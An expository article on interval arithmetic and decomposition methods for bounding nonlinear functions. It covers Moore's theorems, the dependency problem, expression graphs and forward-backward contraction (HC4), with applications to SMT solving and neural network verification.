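# Interval and decomposition methods for bounding nonlinear functions, from SMT solvers to neural network verification

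## Bounding a function over a range of inputs

Interval and decomposition methods prove that a function stays within certain limits over a whole region of inputs. They decompose the formula into elementary operations, such as an addition, a multiplication or an exponential, and compute a range that is guaranteed to contain the result of each operation. When the ranges are too wide to be useful, they also decompose the region into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each piece. Engineers use these methods to check formulas in flight software, and computer scientists build them into solvers for nonlinear constraints and tools that prove properties of neural networks.

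The American mathematician Ramon Moore did the most to develop the underlying arithmetic. His 1962 Stanford thesis, listed in Netlib's bibliography of his work, was on interval arithmetic and automatic error analysis in digital computing. Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis* was the first to collect the results that he and others had found, as Alefeld recalls in *Ramon E. Moore and 45 Years of Interval Analysis*.

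### Testing points and enclosing ranges

The basic question is whether f(x) stays below a limit L for every x in a box. An interval [a, b] is the set of all numbers from a to b. A box is a product of intervals, one for each variable, so a box in two variables is a rectangle. The range of f on a box is the set of values f takes there, and an enclosure is an interval, or some other set, that provably contains the range. If the upper end of an enclosure is below L, then f(x) is below L for every x in the box.

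Testing cannot deliver that answer, because any box with some width holds infinitely many points. Gustafson (2015), in *Kahan’s “Smooth Surprise”*, gives an example from the numerical analyst William Kahan. The task is to find the minimum of

f(x) = log(|3(1 − x) + 1|)/80 + x² + 1, for 0.8 ≤ x ≤ 2.

The function f has no minimum, because it falls without limit as x approaches 4/3, where the argument of the logarithm is zero. Testing half a million points in double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, misses this and gives a minimum of about 1.65 at x = 0.8. With the natural logarithm, f drops below 1.65 only within about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of 4/3, while neighbouring double-precision numbers in that area are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. Even testing every double-precision number in the range would miss the drop, since f is still about 2.33 at the one nearest to 4/3.

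When x ranges over [1.3, 1.4], 1 − x lies between −0.4 and −0.3, 3(1 − x) + 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.1, and its absolute value lies between 0 and 0.2. The logarithm has no lower limit on this range, so the enclosure of f on [1.3, 1.4] extends down to −∞. The same steps give [1.61, 2.70] on the piece [0.8, 1.3] and [2.93, 5.01] on the piece [1.4, 2]. These calculations prove that f stays above 1.6 on the two outer pieces but do not settle whether it does on the middle one. Pacific Tech's *Interval methods* describes a plotting program that uses the same effect to mark a valley narrower than a pixel.

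The infinite lower end does not by itself prove that f is unbounded below on [1.3, 1.4], because an enclosure may be wider than the range. It shows only that the calculation produced no lower bound.

### Rules for single operations

Daumas, Lester and Muñoz (2007), in *Verified Real Number Calculations*, set out the interval rules for a library in PVS, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The rules for arithmetic and for increasing functions need only the endpoints:

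| Operation | Resulting interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] | [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] | [1, 5] − [2, 3] = [−2, 3] |
| [a, b] × [c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−1, 1] × [−3, −2] = [−3, 3] |
| [a, b] / [c, d], with 0 outside [c, d] | [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c] | [1, 2] / [4, 5] = [0.2, 0.5] |
| [a, b]ⁿ, n odd | [aⁿ, bⁿ] | [−2, 1]³ = [−8, 1] |
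| [a, b]ⁿ, n even | [aⁿ, bⁿ] if a ≥ 0; [bⁿ, aⁿ] if b ≤ 0; otherwise [0, max(aⁿ, bⁿ)] | [−2, 1]² = [0, 4] |
| g([a, b]), g increasing | [g(a), g(b)] | exp([0, 1]) = [1, e] |

Subtraction pairs opposite endpoints because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second is as large as possible. Multiplication needs all four endpoint products because a negative factor can turn a lower bound into an upper one. These four are enough because, with one factor fixed, the product is linear in the other and reaches its extremes at an endpoint. Even powers have their own rule because interval multiplication treats the factors as independent even when they are the same variable, which is called the dependency problem. In the table's example, [−2, 1] × [−2, 1] gives [−2, 4], which includes negative numbers even though the square of a real number is never negative.

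The rule in the table does not define division by an interval that contains zero. In *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*, van Emden and Moa define X/Y for this case too, as the smallest interval that contains every z with z × y = x for some x in X and y in Y. Under this definition, 1/[0, 2] is [0.5, ∞] and 1/[−1, 1] is the whole real line. Both are valid enclosures, but the second does not bound the result.

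The rule for increasing functions covers exp, the logarithm, the square root and the arctangent. A computer cannot evaluate exp exactly, so Daumas and colleagues replace g(a) with a rational number provably below it and g(b) with one provably above it. For exponents between −1 and 0, the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … supplies both bounds, because its partial sums fall alternately above and below the true value. For exp(−1), stopping after the fourth-power term gives 0.375 and stopping after the fifth gives 0.3666…, while the true value is 0.3678…. Adding terms brings the bounds as close together as needed.

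The sine both rises and falls, so its values at the endpoints of an interval may not bound it. On [1, 2], the endpoint values are sin(1) ≈ 0.841 and sin(2) ≈ 0.909, but the interval contains π/2, where the sine reaches 1. Correct bounds can be found by first checking whether the input interval contains a crest or a trough. If it contains neither, the sine is monotone there and the endpoint values are the bounds, in swapped order where the sine falls. A crest sets the upper bound to 1, and a trough sets the lower bound to −1. Daumas and colleagues use this method for intervals that lie within [−π, 0] or [0, π]. For most other intervals, their library returns [−1, 1], which is loose but correct.

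### From single operations to whole formulas

All these rules share the inclusion property: if x lies in X and y lies in Y, the result of the operation on x and y lies in the interval that the rule gives for X and Y. The property extends to formulas of any length, so replacing each variable by its interval and each operation by its interval version gives an interval that encloses the formula's range. A draft IEEE standard for interval arithmetic (2012) attributes this result to Moore and calls it the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic.

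The proof is by induction on the depth of the formula, meaning how deeply its operations are nested. Fix any point in the box. At depth zero the formula is a single variable or constant, whose value lies in its interval by definition. Now suppose the claim holds up to some depth, and take a formula one level deeper, say e₁ × e₂. Let u and v be the values of e₁ and e₂ at the fixed point, and let U and V be the intervals computed for e₁ and e₂. By assumption, u lies in U and v lies in V, so by the rule for interval multiplication uv lies in U × V, which is the interval the evaluation returns for the whole formula. The same step works for every other operation with the inclusion property. Since the point was arbitrary, the interval contains the entire range.

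Van Emden and Moa wrote out this induction because they could find no earlier text that defined what it means for an expression to compute a function. The distinction between expression and function matters in practice because two expressions can compute the same function but produce different enclosures. This happens because interval evaluation follows the written formula step by step. The theorem guarantees that each enclosure is valid, but not that it is tight.

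Bounding each term separately shows that exp(x) + y² stays below 8 when x is in [0, 1] and y is in [1, 2]. The exponential lies in [1, 2.72] and the square in [1, 4], so the sum lies in [2, 6.72]. Daumas and colleagues use the same method on a formula from a NASA algorithm for spacing aircraft, to prove that an aircraft flying at 250 knots with a bank angle of 35° turns at between 3 and 3.1 degrees per second. A direct proof using trigonometric identities takes about a page, but the PVS library proves the result automatically.

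A computer often cannot store an interval's endpoints exactly. The decimal 0.1, for example, has no finite binary expansion, and the nearest double-precision number is slightly larger, about 0.1000000000000000056. An interval with that number as its lower end would exclude 0.1. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The constant 0.1 becomes the interval between the closest machine number below it and the closest one above it, and the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] runs from a + c rounded down to b + d rounded up. *Evaluation using Interval Arithmetic* gives an example with four decimal digits, in which the square of [2.278, 2.280] is exactly [5.189284, 5.1984] and the computed interval is [5.189, 5.199]. The computed interval is slightly wider than the exact one and contains all of it. Programs that evaluate real-valued expressions to a guaranteed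 accuracy typically use interval arithmetic with outward rounding at high precision, according to *Fast Mixed-Precision Real Evaluation* (2025).

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every problem in the class it accepts. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound.

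Interval evaluation with outward rounding is sound by the inclusion property, but it is incomplete, even with better arithmetic. For example, it cannot prove that (√2)² ≤ 2 by enclosing √2 in an interval and squaring it. With √2 in [1.41421, 1.41422], the square lies in [1.99998, 2.00002], which neither confirms nor refutes the claim. More digits bring the upper bound closer to 2, but it always stays above 2. Daumas and colleagues attribute the difficulty to comparing real numbers through approximations. Sufficiently fine intervals can separate two different numbers, but no finite amount of refinement can establish that two numbers are equal. Their library avoids the problem in some cases by simplifying the formula before evaluating it.

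### Proof as the absence of a counterexample

The statement "f(x) < L for all x in the box" is true exactly when the constraints "x is in the box" and "f(x) ≥ L" have no common solution. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, states the general rule that a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of values to its variables, if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable. One can therefore prove a property by showing that no assignment satisfies its negation.

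An SMT solver is a program for that kind of question. The letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories. The solver receives constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment of values makes the whole combination true. An example over the real numbers is

(x + y ≤ 0 and x − 2y < 10) or x > 100,

which x = 0, y = 0 satisfies. When the constraints are the negation of a property, the answer "unsatisfiable" is a proof of the property, and a satisfying assignment is a counterexample to it. For linear constraints like these, complete algorithms exist. Once cosine and other transcendental functions may appear, satisfiability becomes undecidable, as Albarghouthi notes, so no sound solver for that whole class can be complete.

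For this purpose, a neural network can be treated as a long formula that passes a list of numbers through layers. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, with the weights and constants fixed by training. An activation function then acts on each sum. Two common choices are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Both are increasing, so the endpoint rule applies to them directly. The rules for sums and products apply to the affine layers.

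Questions about neural networks often amount to bounding a function over a box of inputs. Albarghouthi describes one for a network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network gives each manoeuvre a score and picks the lowest. The property is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. Another common property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the network's classification unchanged. If each pixel's brightness in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit can vary by up to 0.1, the possible inputs form a box in 784 dimensions.

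The network y = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), with one affine step and one ReLU, illustrates the whole procedure on the box where x₁ is in [0, 1] and x₂ is in [2, 3]. To prove that y < 6, a verifier adds the constraint y ≥ 6 and looks for a solution. Interval arithmetic bounds 2x₁ + x₂ within [2, 5], and the ReLU does not change that interval. No number in it is 6 or more, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the property holds. The interval neither proves nor refutes the claim y < 4.5, but the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 refutes it by giving y = 5.

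Albarghouthi also applies "sound" and "complete" to the constraints that encode a network. An encoding is sound if it allows everything the network can do, and complete if it allows nothing else. Linear constraints can encode the ReLU both soundly and completely, but not the sigmoid, so he encloses the sigmoid's curve in a staircase of boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything from 0.5 to 0.73. (Strictly, the upper bound must be rounded up to 0.74, since the sigmoid of 1 is 0.7310….) If these looser constraints are unsatisfiable, the property holds for the real network as well. A solution to them doesn't prove that the property fails, because it may pair an input with an output that the network never produces.

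## Breaking a formula into elementary operations

Before a computer can apply the interval rules to a formula, it needs an explicit record of how the operations are nested. *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, by Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, describes the usual procedure, in which the program first parses the formula into a sequence of elementary operations and then replaces each operation with its interval version. Constraint solvers often also give every intermediate result its own variable, so that they can store a range for it and narrow that range later.

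### A list of small constraints

Suppose a solver must prove that xy + exp(x) < 2 when x is in [0, 1] and y is in [−2, −1]. The solver looks for a counterexample, so it receives the constraint xy + exp(x) ≥ 2. The outermost operation on the left side is addition, with operands xy and exp(x). The operands of the product and the exponential are variables, so the parsing stops there.

These operations form an expression graph, with one node for each variable and each operation and an edge from each operand to the operation that uses it. Two edges leave the node for x, because the product and the exponential both use x. Following the edges never leads back to the starting node, since every value depends only on values computed before it. Naming the result of each operation turns the graph into a list:

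- v₁ = x × y
- v₂ = exp(x)
- v₃ = v₁ + v₂
- v₃ ≥ 2

No line contains more than three variables. The last line contains only v₃, so the solver can record it by limiting v₃ to [2, ∞) instead of storing a constraint.

IEEE's *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic* (2013) treats the graph, the list and the ordinary formula as equivalent notations, as long as each variable has at most one defining equation. In *Interval Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs for Global Optimization* (2003), Schichl and Neumaier store the intervals on the graph's nodes and also represent the constraints of an optimization problem as nodes.

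Talbot (2025), in *Decomposition and Preprocessing of Ternary Constraint Networks*, writes the procedure as a recursive function. His problems have integer variables, but the recursion for arithmetic works the same way over the real numbers. The function takes a term and returns the name of a variable that holds its value, together with the constraints that define that variable:

- For a variable, it returns the variable itself and adds nothing.
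- For a constant, it creates a variable whose range is that single number.
- For a term t₁ ⊙ t₂, where ⊙ is any binary operator, it first processes t₁ and t₂ and receives two names, y and z. It then creates a new variable x and adds the constraint x = y ⊙ z.

A long sum becomes a chain of two-term additions. For a + b + c + d, the constraints are s₁ = a + b, s₂ = s₁ + c and s₃ = s₂ + d. Talbot calls the result a ternary constraint network because each constraint links three variables.

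Talbot needs only eight operators: addition, multiplication, division, remainder, min, max, = and ≤. The constraint x = y − z becomes y = x + z, and |x| becomes max(x, 0 − x). A comparison produces a variable that is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 otherwise, so b = (y ≤ z) also has three variables. For these 0/1 variables, "and" is min and "or" is max. He keeps division because integer division is not the inverse of multiplication. Over the reals, y = x × z can replace x = y / z only where z is not zero, since 0 = x × 0 holds for every x.

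Talbot proves that each solution of the original constraints corresponds to exactly one solution of the ternary network. In the example, x and y determine v₁ and v₂, and these determine v₃. The decomposition is therefore exact as long as all the constraints hold together. It becomes loose when the solver starts to describe each variable by an interval.

### Evaluating the graph forwards

A forward evaluation visits the nodes in the order of the list and computes an interval for each:

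- v₁ lies in [0, 1] × [−2, −1] = [−2, 0].
- v₂ lies in exp([0, 1]), which [1, 2.72] encloses.
- v₃ lies in [−2, 0] + [1, 2.72] = [−2 + 1, 0 + 2.72] = [−1, 2.72].

Substituting the intervals into the formula gives [0, 1] × [−2, −1] + exp([0, 1]). This has the same result as working through the list, because it applies the same three operations to the same intervals. The two results agree for any formula, since the list contains the formula's own operations, with inner operations before outer ones. This enclosure is the natural interval extension of the formula. *Subdomain Separability in Global Optimization* (2020) defines it directly on the evaluation sequence, by replacing each elementary function with its interval version.

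The enclosure does not prove the claim, since [−1, 2.72] overlaps [2, ∞). The claim is still true, because the actual range is about [0.61, 1.72]. The computed upper end is too high because it combines v₁ = 0, which requires x = 0, with v₂ = e, which requires x = 1, and no point of the box produces both.

### The dependency problem

The simplest case is x − x, which is zero for every x. On [0, 1], interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is twice as wide as the input. The subtraction rule uses only the endpoints of the two intervals, not the fact that both stand for the same number, so its result covers every pairing of one value from each interval.

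The function f(x) = x(1 − x) on [0, 1] shows how much the written form matters. Its true range is [0, 0.25]. Three ways of writing it produce three enclosures:

| Expression | Intermediate intervals | Enclosure | Width relative to the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | 1 − x in [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 4 times |
| x − x² | x² in [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 8 times |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | x − 1/2 in [−1/2, 1/2], its square in [0, 1/4] | [0, 0.25] | exact |

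The third result depends on the rule for even powers. Ordinary interval multiplication would bound the square by [−1/4, 1/4] and widen the final enclosure to [0, 0.5].

The dependency problem arises because interval evaluation treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. For x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, it computes the exact range of x(1 − x′) over the square where x and x′ both run from 0 to 1. That range is [0, 1], with the value 1 attained at x = 1, x′ = 0, but the original function takes only the values on the diagonal x = x′. Rewriting the function as x − x² leads to x − x′² over the same square, which reaches −1 at x = 0, x′ = 1.

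The looseness can grow without limit. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) shows that if a program computes exp(−x) on [0, h] by summing the exponential series term by term in interval arithmetic, the result has a width of at least eʰ − 1. For h = 10, that is more than 22,000, while the true range fits inside [0, 1]. If the exponential is an elementary operation, the endpoint rule gives the exact range in one step. For this reason, a good library has separate rules for common functions instead of breaking them down into additions and multiplications.

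Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) point out in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* that the problem is amplified when each stage of a computation feeds the next. For example, if f is applied repeatedly starting from [0, 1], the true upper bound falls to 0.25, then 0.1875, then about 0.152, but interval evaluation of x(1 − x) returns [0, 1] at every stage.

### When the enclosure is exact

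Moore proved in 1966 that interval evaluation can give a function's exact range when each variable occurs at most once in the expression. In the version of the theorem stated in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020), the natural interval extension of such an expression is the exact range if the function is continuous on the box and the arithmetic is exact.

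The proof works from the innermost operations outwards. A single variable's interval is its exact range by definition. If U and V are the exact ranges of e₁ and e₂, then any number w in U × V is a product uv, with u in U and v in V. Some setting of the variables in e₁ produces u, and some setting of those in e₂ produces v. Since e₁ and e₂ share no variable, the two settings combine into one point of the box, where e₁ × e₂ equals w. Hence U × V contains nothing outside the range of e₁ × e₂. The same argument covers the other operations. When e₁ and e₂ share a variable, the two settings may conflict, as x = 0 and x = 1 did in the example with the exponential.

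Continuity guarantees that the ranges have no gaps. Without it, the theorem can fail even if the variable occurs only once. On [−1, 1], the expression (1/x)² is at least 1 wherever it is defined. The values of 1/x are either at most −1 or at least 1, but the smallest interval that contains them all is the whole real line. Squaring that interval gives [0, ∞], which wrongly includes values below 1. Walster (2001), in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, traces such failures to the way division works when infinity counts as a number, and proposes a larger number system in which the theorem holds.

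The condition on variables is sufficient but not necessary. On [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 2] for x + x, because both occurrences of x are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. It overestimates the range when increasing a repeated variable raises the result through one occurrence and lowers it through another.

### Sharing repeated parts

The IEEE draft illustrates its notation with the formula

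y = √(x₂² + 1) − x₁/√(x₂² + 1).

Written out in full, the formula contains eight operations, because the square root and everything under it appear twice. The graph can represent the root as a single node s with two outgoing edges, so that it is computed only once. The list then has five operations, ending with v = x₁/s and y = s − v.

Sharing preserves the function, the solutions and every interval of the forward evaluation. According to another draft of the IEEE standard, repeating the subexpression takes extra time but does not change the numerical results. Sharing therefore does not solve the dependency problem. The node s occurs once in the graph, but two later operations use it, and each receives only its interval. With x₁ in [−2, −1] and x₂ in [0, 1], s lies in about [1, 1.41] and x₁/s in about [−2, −0.71], so the enclosure of y is about [1.71, 3.41], while the true range is [2, 3].

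Lorkowski, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Every Function Computable by an Arithmetic SUE Expression…*, define a single-use expression (SUE) as one in which each variable and each intermediate result is used at most once in later operations, so the graph must be a tree. If the rule counted only variables, v = exp(x) followed by v − v would qualify, since x appears in only one line.

The list of constraints contains the information needed to avoid the loss. For x(1 − x), the constraint r = 1 − x places the pair (x, r) on the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Storing only the separate ranges [0, 1] for x and [0, 1] for r replaces that segment with the whole square, including the corner (1, 1) that produces the loose upper bound of 1. Enclosures that also record how an intermediate value depends on the inputs can keep some of this information.

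Sharing a subexpression helps more when several constraints restrict it. In one of Talbot's examples, the integer constraints are x = y + z, w = y + z and x = (y = z), with x in [0, 1] and w in [1, 2]. Taken separately, these constraints do not narrow any range. But x and w both equal y + z, so they can be merged, and the only value in both ranges is 1. Since x = 1, y = z is true and the sum is 2y. No integer y satisfies 2y = 1, so the problem has no solution.

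In *Exploiting Common Subexpressions in Numerical CSPs*, Araya, Neveu and Trombettoni (2008) proved, and confirmed in experiments, that sharing certain subexpressions can remove more of the box during constraint solving, as well as reduce the number of operations. They report an earlier claim by Vu, Schichl, Sam-Haroud and Neumaier that sharing saves time only by reducing the number of operations.

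### Rewriting before decomposing

Since the enclosure depends on how the formula is written, a program can try to improve the formula before breaking it up, for example by factoring it. Daumas and colleagues give the rule behind factoring, subdistributivity: for intervals X, Y and Z, X × (Y + Z) always lies inside X × Y + X × Z. The expanded form can give a wider interval because it uses X twice.

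Simplifying an expression can determine whether a proof succeeds. Daumas and colleagues consider the claim 2x − x ≥ 0 on [0, 1]. Interval evaluation gives [−1, 2], which does not prove it. Splitting the input does not help, because a piece [0, w] gives [−w, 2w], whose lower end is negative for every w > 0. Simplifying the expression to x gives [0, 1], which proves the claim.

For polynomials, a common choice is the Horner form, which factors out one x at a time, turning a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ into a₀ + x(a₁ + x(a₂ + a₃x)). Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* that this form typically needs fewer interval operations and often gives tighter enclosures. For example, rewriting x − x² as x(1 − x) halves the width of the enclosure on [0, 1].

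It does not always help. On [−1, 1], the true range of x² + x is [−0.25, 2]. The expanded form gives [0, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 2], while the Horner form x(x + 1) gives [−1, 1] × [0, 2] = [−2, 2]. The expanded form is tighter here because the even-power rule applies to x², and factoring breaks up the square. (Subdistributivity compares x(x + 1) with x × x + x, not with x² + x.)

Completing the square solves the problem for every quadratic in one variable. Kosheleva and colleagues explain that ax² + bx + c equals a(x − p)² + q, where p = −b/(2a) and q = c − b²/(4a). The variable now occurs once, so the enclosure is exact. With a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the third form in the table above.

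Some fractions can be rewritten in a similar way. If x₁ and x₂ both lie in [1, 2], interval arithmetic bounds x₁/(x₁ + x₂) by [1, 2]/[2, 4] = [0.25, 1]. Dividing the numerator and denominator by x₁ produces 1/(1 + x₂/x₁), in which each variable occurs once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [1/3, 2/3].

Many formulas cannot be rewritten so that each variable appears only once. Lorkowski and colleagues prove that a single-use expression built from the four arithmetic operations always equals a ratio of two multilinear functions, which are linear in each variable separately. Even some multilinear functions, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, have no single-use form. A single-use expression for this function would have to combine two of the variables first, say x₁ and x₂, into a value a(x₁, x₂), then combine that value with x₃. The ratio of the function's derivatives with respect to x₁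 and x₂ would then not depend on x₃. But that ratio is (x₂ + x₃)/(x₁ + x₃), which depends on x₃.

Allowing more elementary operations helps, but it does not always give exact ranges. Kosheleva and colleagues allow integer powers, min, max and any other operation whose output endpoints are piecewise rational functions of its input endpoints (each piece is a ratio of polynomials). They show that no combination of these operations gives the exact range of x³ − xy on every box. For a fixed y between 1 and 3, the minimum over x in [0, 1] is −2(y/3)^(3/2). This contains a square root, which no finite combination of piecewise rational functions can produce. The minimum is easy to find with calculus, so the difficulty comes from breaking the formula into these operations rather than from the function itself.

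Computing exact ranges is also NP-hard, even for polynomials in several variables. A fast rule that rewrote every polynomial into a short form with an exact enclosure would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Kosheleva and colleagues describe the practical question of when an exact form exists, and which one to use, as still open. Solvers therefore rely on rewritings that often help but are not guaranteed to give the best available result.

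### How much the problem grows

Decomposing a single arithmetic formula creates constraints and variables in proportion to its length. A formula with n binary operations produces n constraints and n new variables if no subexpression repeats, plus variables for the constants. For example, a sum of 100 variables becomes 99 constraints, with new variables for the 98 intermediate sums and the final result.

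Talbot measured the growth on problems from the 2024 competition for MiniZinc, a language for describing constraint problems. He compared each network with the one the solver Choco builds for the same problem. Choco accepts global constraints, which state a condition on many variables at once, such as requiring them all to differ. Talbot's solver does not, so the MiniZinc compiler first expands them into simpler constraints. The table gives the network sizes over 89 problems as multiples of the Choco network's size.

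| Stage | Variables: median | Variables: mean | Variables: maximum | Constraints: median | Constraints: mean | Constraints: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global constraints expanded | 1.86 | 9.42 | 112 | 2.95 | 24.94 | 487 |
| Ternary network | 7.97 | 53.61 | 1,133 | 6.21 | 76.68 | 1,837 |
| After preprocessing | 4.76 | 22.06 | 345 | 4.33 | 36.39 | 746 |

Preprocessing merges repeated subexpressions, simplifies constraints such as x = y + 0 and deletes those that the variables' ranges already guarantee. It took a median of 0.91 seconds, but the mean was about 24 seconds because a few problems took much longer. The mean growth in variables and constraints also far exceeds the median because a minority of problems grow enormously. In his introduction, where he counts 100 problems, Talbot gives slightly different median growth factors of 4.8 for variables and 4.5 for constraints,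 and reports that 12 problems remain more than 100 times larger than the originals.

These figures do not apply directly to nonlinear formulas over the reals. The competition problems use integers, and part of the growth comes from expanding global constraints, which a formula made only of sums, products and exponentials does not contain.

A solver can avoid most of the extra variables by keeping each constraint as a tree and computing the intermediate intervals as it traverses the tree. Talbot notes that the solvers Choco and OR-Tools work this way, and that earlier research found that full decomposition hurts performance. He accepts the larger constraint network because its uniform constraints suit graphics processors, which run fastest when many threads do the same kind of work on regularly arranged data. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*,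 Tsao and Talbot use the same decomposition over real intervals and name the rapid growth of the constraint network as one of their two main bottlenecks.

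## Using constraints to shrink the input ranges

Interval evaluation alone could not prove that xy + exp(x) stays below 2 for x in [0, 1] and y in [−2, −1]. But a solver that looks for a counterexample can work backwards from the condition xy + exp(x) ≥ 2. Since xy is never positive on this box, a counterexample needs exp(x) ≥ 2, so x must be at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The solver can therefore discard more than two thirds of the range of x without losing any counterexample.

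### Contractors

A contractor is a procedure that shrinks a box without removing any solution of a constraint. Ninin (2015), in *Global Optimization based on Contractor Programming*, states two requirements that a contractor C must meet on every box B:

- C(B) lies inside B.
- C(B) contains every solution that B contains.

If C(B) is empty, B contains no solution. When the constraint describes counterexamples to a property, this proves that the property holds on B. A non-empty result is inconclusive, because contraction can leave a non-empty box even when B contains no solution.

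These two requirements make a contractor safe but not necessarily useful, since a procedure that returns every box unchanged meets both. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) sets further conditions for contractors inside an SMT solver.

A contractor can use any method that meets the requirements. IBEX's *Contractors*, part of the manual for an open-source C++ library, counts camera software as a contractor if it narrows a picture to a region of interest. Since every contractor takes a box and returns a box, a program can combine them. If two constraints must both hold, the program applies one contractor after the other. If at least one must hold, it applies each contractor to the original box and returns the smallest box that contains both results.

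### The forward-backward algorithm

Benhamou, Goualard and colleagues (1999), in *Revising Hull and Box Consistency*, introduced HC4, an algorithm for contracting a box with a system of constraints. Its procedure for a single constraint, HC4-revise, works on the constraint's expression graph:

1. Evaluate the expression forwards, from the variables to the final operation, and store an interval at each node.
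2. Intersect the final node's interval with the values that the constraint allows, such as [0, 0] for f = 0 or [2, ∞) for f ≥ 2.
3. Work backwards from the final node to the variables. At each operation, compute the values that each operand can take, given the intervals of the result and the other operand. Intersect them with the operand's stored interval.
4. If a variable occurs several times, intersect the intervals from all its occurrences.
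5. If any intersection is empty, stop and report that the box contains no solution.

Step 3 needs an inverse rule for each elementary operation, found by solving the operation for one of its operands. In the table, X, Y and Z are the stored intervals of x, y and z.

| Operation | New interval for x | New interval for y |
|---|---|---|
| z = x + y | X ∩ (Z − Y) | Y ∩ (Z − X) |
| z = x − y | X ∩ (Z + Y) | Y ∩ (X − Z) |
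| z = x × y | X ∩ (Z / Y) | Y ∩ (Z / X) |
| z = x / y | X ∩ (Z × Y) | Y ∩ (X / Z) |
| z = xⁿ, n odd | X ∩ the n-th roots of Z | |
| z = xⁿ, n even | the smallest interval containing all x in X with xⁿ in Z | |
| z = exp(x) | X ∩ ln(Z) | |
| z = ln(x) | X ∩ exp(Z) | |
| z = max(x, y) | X ∩ Z if Y lies entirely below Z; otherwise remove the part of X above Z | the same with x and y exchanged |

Division here follows van Emden and Moa's definition, which allows zero in the divisor. If Z and Y both contain zero, the rule for multiplication removes nothing from X.

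Consider x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. The forward pass puts y² in [0, 16] and x − y² in [−15, 2]. The constraint narrows the range of x − y² to [0, 0]. The backward pass then inverts the subtraction, which narrows y² to [0, 16] ∩ ([1, 2] − [0, 0]) = [1, 2] and leaves the range of x unchanged. Inverting the square narrows y to [1, √2], about a tenth of its original width.

If y started in [−4, 4], the solutions would lie in two pieces, [−√2, −1] and [1, √2]. A box stores only one interval for each variable, so the algorithm would return [−√2, √2], including the gap between the pieces.

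HC4-revise also proves the claim that xy + exp(x) stays below 2 on the whole box. Let v₁ = xy, v₂ = exp(x) and v₃ = v₁ + v₂. A counterexample must satisfy the constraint v₃ ≥ 2, which cuts the range of v₃ from [−1, 2.72] to [2, 2.72]. The inverse rules for addition then give v₁ ≥ 2 − 2.72 = −0.72 and v₂ ≥ 2. Inverting the exponential gives x ≥ 0.69, and inverting the product gives x ≤ 0.72 because y is at most −1. On this narrower range of x, a second forward pass gives v₁ ≤ −0.69 and v₂ ≤ 2.06, so v₃ is at most 1.37. This contradicts v₃ ≥ 2, so no counterexample exists.

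When no variable repeats in an expression, one forward and one backward pass contract the variables' ranges as far as these rules allow. Goualard and Granvilliers prove this in *Directional Consistency for Continuous Numerical Constraints* by treating the expression as a tree. The forward pass carries information from every variable to the root, and the backward pass carries it from the root to all the other variables, so applying any rule again removes nothing. For an expression with p operations of at most two operands each, the two passes need at most 3p rule applications. An older method, HC3, stores each operation as a separate constraint and revisits the constraints in arbitrary order, which can take on the order of p² applications.

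For systems of several constraints, Goualard and Granvilliers's worst-case bounds favour HC3 over HC4. In their experiments, however, HC4 was faster on all four families of benchmark problems, and up to 1,000 times faster on equations derived from a nonlinear integral equation. They suggest that with long constraints, a new bound helps most if the solver first uses it throughout the constraint that produced it.

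The dependency problem weakens this method too. For x + x = 1 on [0, 1], HC4-revise removes nothing, because it treats the two occurrences of x separately, and for every value of one there is a value of the other that satisfies the equation. Rewriting equations to remove repeated variables can make solving much faster. One benchmark consists of equations of the form xₖ₊₁ = 3.84xₖ(1 − xₖ), expanded so that xₖ occurs twice. After Goualard and Granvilliers rewrote the system without repeated variables, the solving time fell by a factor of more than 500.

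### Repeating contractors over several constraints

When one constraint shrinks a variable's range, the smaller range can let another constraint shrink the range of a different variable. Suppose x + y = 3 and x − y² = 0. Once y lies in [1, 1.42], the first equation shrinks the range of x from [1, 2] to [1.58, 2]. The second equation then raises the lower bound of y to about 1.25. Repeating these two steps shrinks the box toward the solution, x ≈ 1.697 and y ≈ 1.303.

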